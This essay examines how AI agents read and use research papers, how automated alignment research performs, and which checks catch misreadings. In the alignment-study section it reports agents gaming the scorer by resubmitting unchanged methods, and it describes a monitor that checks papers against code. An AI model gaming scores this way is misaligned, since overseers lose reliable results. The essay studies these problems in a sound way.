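The risk is greatest when the same model reads a paper and checks that reading. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues argue in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) that agents' errors tend to coincide because the agents share training data, training methods and weights (the numbers a model learns in training). A different model would share fewer causes of error, especially if it read the original PDF instead of the text the first model read. A second pass by the same model over the same text may still catch one-off mistakes, but it can also confidently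 repeat a systematic one.

### Research that tolerates misreading

Some misreadings do no lasting harm because a later step exposes them, regardless of who made them. The clearest cases are in mathematics. For more than a decade, the best result on gaps between primes was that infinitely many pairs of primes are at most 246 apart. Julia Stadlmann recently lowered this to 240. GPT-6 Astra then helped establish a bound of 186, and OpenAI's announcement of the model, *GPT-6 Astra*, links to the proof.

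The new proof would be just as valid if the model had misread Stadlmann's bound as 250, as long as no step used the number. If the model had misread a theorem that the proof depends on, a step would fail, and a mathematician could find the gap without knowing what the model had read.

Lean is a language for writing proofs that a computer can check automatically. The program accepts a proof only if every step follows, no matter who or what wrote it. Someone still has to confirm that the formal statement means what mathematicians intended, because an agent that misread the problem could write a valid proof of the wrong theorem.

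A code test similarly runs a program on inputs with known answers, so it catches a misreading that changes the output for those inputs. But it covers only the behaviour that someone thought to test. If the agent trains the small classifier by mistake, the program will run and may pass every test. The agent will then compare its result with the large classifier's 74.8% and may conclude that a useful change to the method does harm, with nothing in the project to contradict that conclusion.

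An agent doesn't have to read a fact correctly the first time if a reliable check would catch the mistake. If tests would expose a mistake in any of 15 of the agent's 20 facts, only the other five have to be right at the first reading, and the chance of that is 77%. The same reading accuracy can be good enough for a project where tests catch most mistakes and far too low for one where they catch few.

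### Automated alignment research

Programs can score some research on AI alignment, which tries to make AI systems behave as people intend, but people have to judge much of it. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, chose ten failures that existing tests can measure, including deception, invented facts and sycophancy, in which a model abandons the truth to agree with a user.

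For each failure, four agents first surveyed the literature. Five research agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 then worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. In each round, an agent proposed a way to train a small open model and described it in a short paper before seeing any results. A monitor compared the paper with the code and rejected the method if the two differed in any important way. The agent then trained the model for about 30 minutes, and a separate program scored it.

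The score on each test was the share of the possible improvement that the method achieved:

$$\frac{\text{new score} - \text{original score}}{\text{perfect score} - \text{original score}}$$

A method that raised a model from 60 to 80 out of 100 would therefore score 0.5. The program combined the scores from three to five tests with a geometric mean, which is zero if any score is zero, so an agent couldn't succeed by improving on one test and ignoring another.

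The agents reduced all ten failures. Their top methods also beat the untrained models on a test the agents had never seen, and the gains held on models up to 4.7 times larger. Experienced researchers had proposed methods for seven of the failures, and on all seven the best agent method beat the best human one, after an average of 6.4 hours.

The comparison with humans was uneven because the 28 researchers had up to eight hours each to develop an idea but could not test and revise it, while the agents' best result was the highest of roughly 150 scored attempts. Chen, Wen and Kirchner say they don't treat it as a direct comparison. The result is better evidence for the value of testing many ideas cheaply than for the quality of any single idea.

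Cheap testing also changes what a misreading costs. An agent that misunderstood a paper and built a poor method would see a low score half an hour later and could try something else. The project needed only one good method, not an unbroken chain of correct facts. If each attempt had just a 5% chance of success, and the attempts were independent, the chance of at least one success in 150 would be:

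$$1 - 0.95^{150} \approx 0.9995$$

The real attempts were far from independent. On sycophancy, 98% of them used the same basic approach, which the agents had taken from the dominant literature. Reading the literature still seemed to help. A run on sycophancy scored 29.4% with the survey and 20.7% without it, but there was only one run of each kind, so the difference could be chance.

Agents can also exploit the score. The team caught cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, most often when agents resubmitted an unchanged method to get a higher score by chance. The team reported no methods from these attempts.

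### What carries over to work that needs judgment

The engineering probably carries over well. In an early trial by the same team, Claude Sonnet 5 created training data for an unfinished version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. The resulting model scored 65% on an alignment audit, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released after full training.

Choosing what to measure is harder to automate. People had selected the ten failures and validated the tests. Their choices mattered because methods that agents optimised on a single test did not generalise. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, recently asked models to design new evaluations. Its staff judged none of the evaluations useful, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review.

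Bowkis and colleagues expect the difficulty to be greatest where it matters most, in assessing whether very capable AI is safe. Researchers can't safely give such an AI the chance to cause a catastrophe and watch what it does, so they have to rely on indirect evidence, such as honesty tests and experiments on weaker models, and judge what it implies. Bowkis and colleagues list drawing a conclusion from a research paper as an example of a task without clear criteria. In safety research, misjudging a paper may not produce a low score soon afterwards, and the first sign of the mistake could be a dangerous system in use.

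Individually sound papers can also lead to a false conclusion. Suppose ten papers by agents each offer evidence that the next model has no hidden goals. Someone who treats the papers as independent will be very confident in that conclusion. But if all ten rely on the same theory of how models behave, and the theory is wrong, the evidence in all of them may be invalid. An agent could summarise each paper perfectly and still miss this problem, because none of the papers may discuss that shared assumption.

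This is an argument about future systems, not an experimental result. Bowkis and colleagues acknowledge that human research has many of the same weaknesses, but they think agents' mistakes will be harder to spot, partly because training rewards work that looks right to human judges. Chen, Wen and Kirchner likewise warn that their results may not extend to open-ended research that is hard to supervise.

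### How soon agents might do most research

Leading AI companies say they are building automated AI researchers, and they have some evidence that this is realistic. In May 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude had written 80% of the code the company merged into its products and systems. METR later estimated that Anthropic's models had improved as much in one year as they previously would have in two, and attributed 80% of the acceleration to AI help with coding. In the critical essay *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Salvaggio (2026) points out that METR stressed its uncertainty and that Anthropic redacted the most useful evidence.

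The newsletter Latent Space, which had early access to GPT-6 Astra, found that the model could choose and train other models, label data, monitor experiments and direct 20 to 50 agents at once. It reports that OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki called Astra the automated research intern he had wanted. OpenAI gave the newsletter generous free use of the model, but its account matches other evidence that agents can manage the engineering.

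The companies' best argument is that this engineering takes up much of a researcher's time and that agents are improving at it very quickly. On Terminal-Bench Science, a test of scientific computing, OpenAI lists 22.4% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 64.6% for GPT-6 Astra. Claude Fable 5 scored 21.4% and its successor, Fable 5.1, scored 52.6%. Fast experiments can also make up for weak judgment, as they did in the alignment study, because an agent that can test 150 ideas in two days doesn't need to know in advance which is best.

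Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, also expect capabilities to keep improving quickly, and they take the automation of AI research seriously. But they see a "growing chasm" between tasks with easily verified answers and open-ended ones. One plausible reason is that developers can train a model through trial and error when a program can mark each attempt, but it may take months to tell whether a research question was a good choice. Kirgis and colleagues, who include all three authors, argue that agents can't find hypotheses worth testing, or recognise that an approach has failed, just by improving a score.

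The original authors judged both of the agents' NeurIPS attempts poor enough to reject. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) reports on InnovationEval, which tests whether agents can invent a training technique as good as one from a human paper they have never seen. The best attempts achieved 15% of the human technique's gains, despite using thousands of dollars' worth of computing time.

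These results are stronger evidence that a gap exists than that it is growing. Showing a trend takes repeated measurements, and two NeurIPS papers and one training technique are only early results. The NeurIPS attempts also used Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which newer models have since overtaken. Kapoor and colleagues plan to repeat their evaluations regularly, which would show whether judgment is improving too. The companies' evidence is also limited because it mostly measures code and much of it is self-reported.

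The two positions are also more compatible than they look. METR's estimate describes a company where people still choose the projects, so AI can double the pace of research without replacing their judgment. The positions differ on what happens next, which depends on whether practice on checkable tasks teaches models to judge uncheckable ones. If it does, agents could soon run whole projects. Otherwise, faster experiments will leave people with more results to judge.

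Even then, faster research wouldn't speed up everything that depends on it. Kapoor and colleagues point to medicine, where AI may find drugs sooner but clinical trials still take years. They see this as a reason to ask how trials could become faster, not as proof that AI will have little effect.

### The check each task needs

The choice between a copilot and an autonomous agent doesn't have to be the same for a whole project. The consequences of a mistake differ by task, and so does the cost of catching it:

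| Task | Mistake with a copilot | Mistake by an agent working alone | Check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triage (choosing papers to read) | The scientist never sees a relevant paper | The agent repeats published work | See whether the search finds relevant papers that the scientist already knows |
| Explanation | The scientist misunderstands the method until something seems odd | The agent builds the misunderstanding into its code | Compare the explanation with the paper, then reproduce a known result |
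| Error search | The scientist wastes time on a false alarm | The agent "corrects" something that was right | Confirm each error before changing anything |
| Extraction | The scientist copies a wrong number | The agent uses the number as its baseline | Compare the number and its labels with the original table |
| Synthesis | The scientist believes in a consensus that doesn't exist | The agent treats an open question as settled | Look for papers that disagree, and ask a specialist to read the result |
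| Choosing a direction | The scientist considers a poor suggestion | The agent spends its budget on it | Have a scientist decide, then run a small experiment with a limit set in advance |

Extraction is the easiest to check. A scientist who spends two minutes on each fact could compare all 20 in the earlier example with their sources in 40 minutes. This is short compared with experiments that run for days, so even a mostly autonomous project could reasonably pause for it before the first expensive run. A program can do part of the checking for numbers from the agent's own experiments by comparing each claim with the labels in the results files.

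Before changing the classifier's training method, an agent can also test its explanation of the paper by trying to reproduce the original 74.8%. If it fails, it should reread the paper before trying to measure an improvement.

Missed papers are harder to notice, because nothing in the output shows that they exist. A scientist can test a search against relevant papers they already know. If it finds only six out of ten, it has probably missed many others. The test works best if the ten include old and obscure papers, since almost any search will find the famous ones.

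Synthesis and choosing a research direction depend most on the scientist. No program can grade the results, and in TASTE the best model did barely better than guessing at choosing between research proposals. An agent can still help by listing options, finding earlier attempts and running pilot experiments. But when a wrong choice would waste months, someone who knows the field should decide.

### Whether the person in charge understands the work

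These checks all assume that the scientist understands the work well enough to carry them out. A small trial at the journal *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* (TMLR) suggests that some authors don't. In August 2026 Nihar Shah, one of its editors-in-chief, picked ten submissions that the journal was about to reject without review and invited their authors to discuss them. *AI-Written Papers Exposed?* (Jiqizhixin, 2026), a Chinese news report, describes the results in detail.

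One author withdrew the paper, another was too busy, and a third didn't turn up. Shah spoke with the authors of the other seven papers:

- For one paper, the author answered every question.
- For three, the authors could explain the general idea but struggled with technical details.
- For three, all with a single author, the author couldn't answer basic questions. One could not find where the paper supported several key results stated in its abstract.

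Two authors who had failed the basic questions later sent written answers. A detection program classified both sets of answers as entirely AI-generated. Such programs can be wrong, but the authors evidently could not give those answers in conversation.

The trial can't show how common the problem is, because Shah chose the papers informally from submissions that already looked weak and didn't compare them with stronger papers or with papers from before AI writing tools. Still, TMLR now rejects about 53% of submissions at this stage, up from about 6% in 2023, so the trial drew on a large group. Shah was concerned about whether authors could take responsibility for what they had submitted. He didn't object to their using AI, and he used a language model himself to help him understand their papers.

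The author who answered everything had made a major error in one of the paper's main conclusions. Shah found it while reading the paper, and the author admitted it. Someone can understand a paper well and still not have checked it. *greCAPTCHA* (Payan, Gyevnár and colleagues, 2026), which Shah co-wrote, uses the term "capacity to verify" for the knowledge and reasoning a person needs to assess work critically, since having this capacity doesn't prove that the person used it.

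The greCAPTCHA system generates an exam from a paper and an author's stated contributions to it, with questions such as why a design choice was appropriate or when the method would fail. In a test, 31 researchers each answered questions about a paper of their own and an unfamiliar one. A randomly chosen exam result on a researcher's own paper would beat a randomly chosen result on an unfamiliar paper about 90% of the time.

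Multiple-choice questions about stated facts were much less useful, at about 60%, where chance is 50%. Jiqizhixin reports that participants could search the PDF for the answers. One participant asked an AI to explain an unfamiliar paper before the exam, but scored 1.3 on it, compared with 51 on their own paper. A single case proves little, but scientists who know a paper only through a copilot's explanation shouldn't assume they could spot its mistakes.

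TMLR's *Towards More Ambitious and Responsible Research* (2026) announces that from January 2027 some authors will have to take a greCAPTCHA interview before their submissions receive full review. The prototype's error rate was at best about 20%, so it could wrongly fail perhaps one genuine author in five. Some participants complained that the grading was too rigid, and others complained that they were asked about work a co-author had done. Payan and colleagues say that a failed answer alone doesn't show that an author lacks the capacity to verify. A conversation like Shah's would be the fairest response to a failed interview, but he spent 20 to 25 hours on just eight papers.
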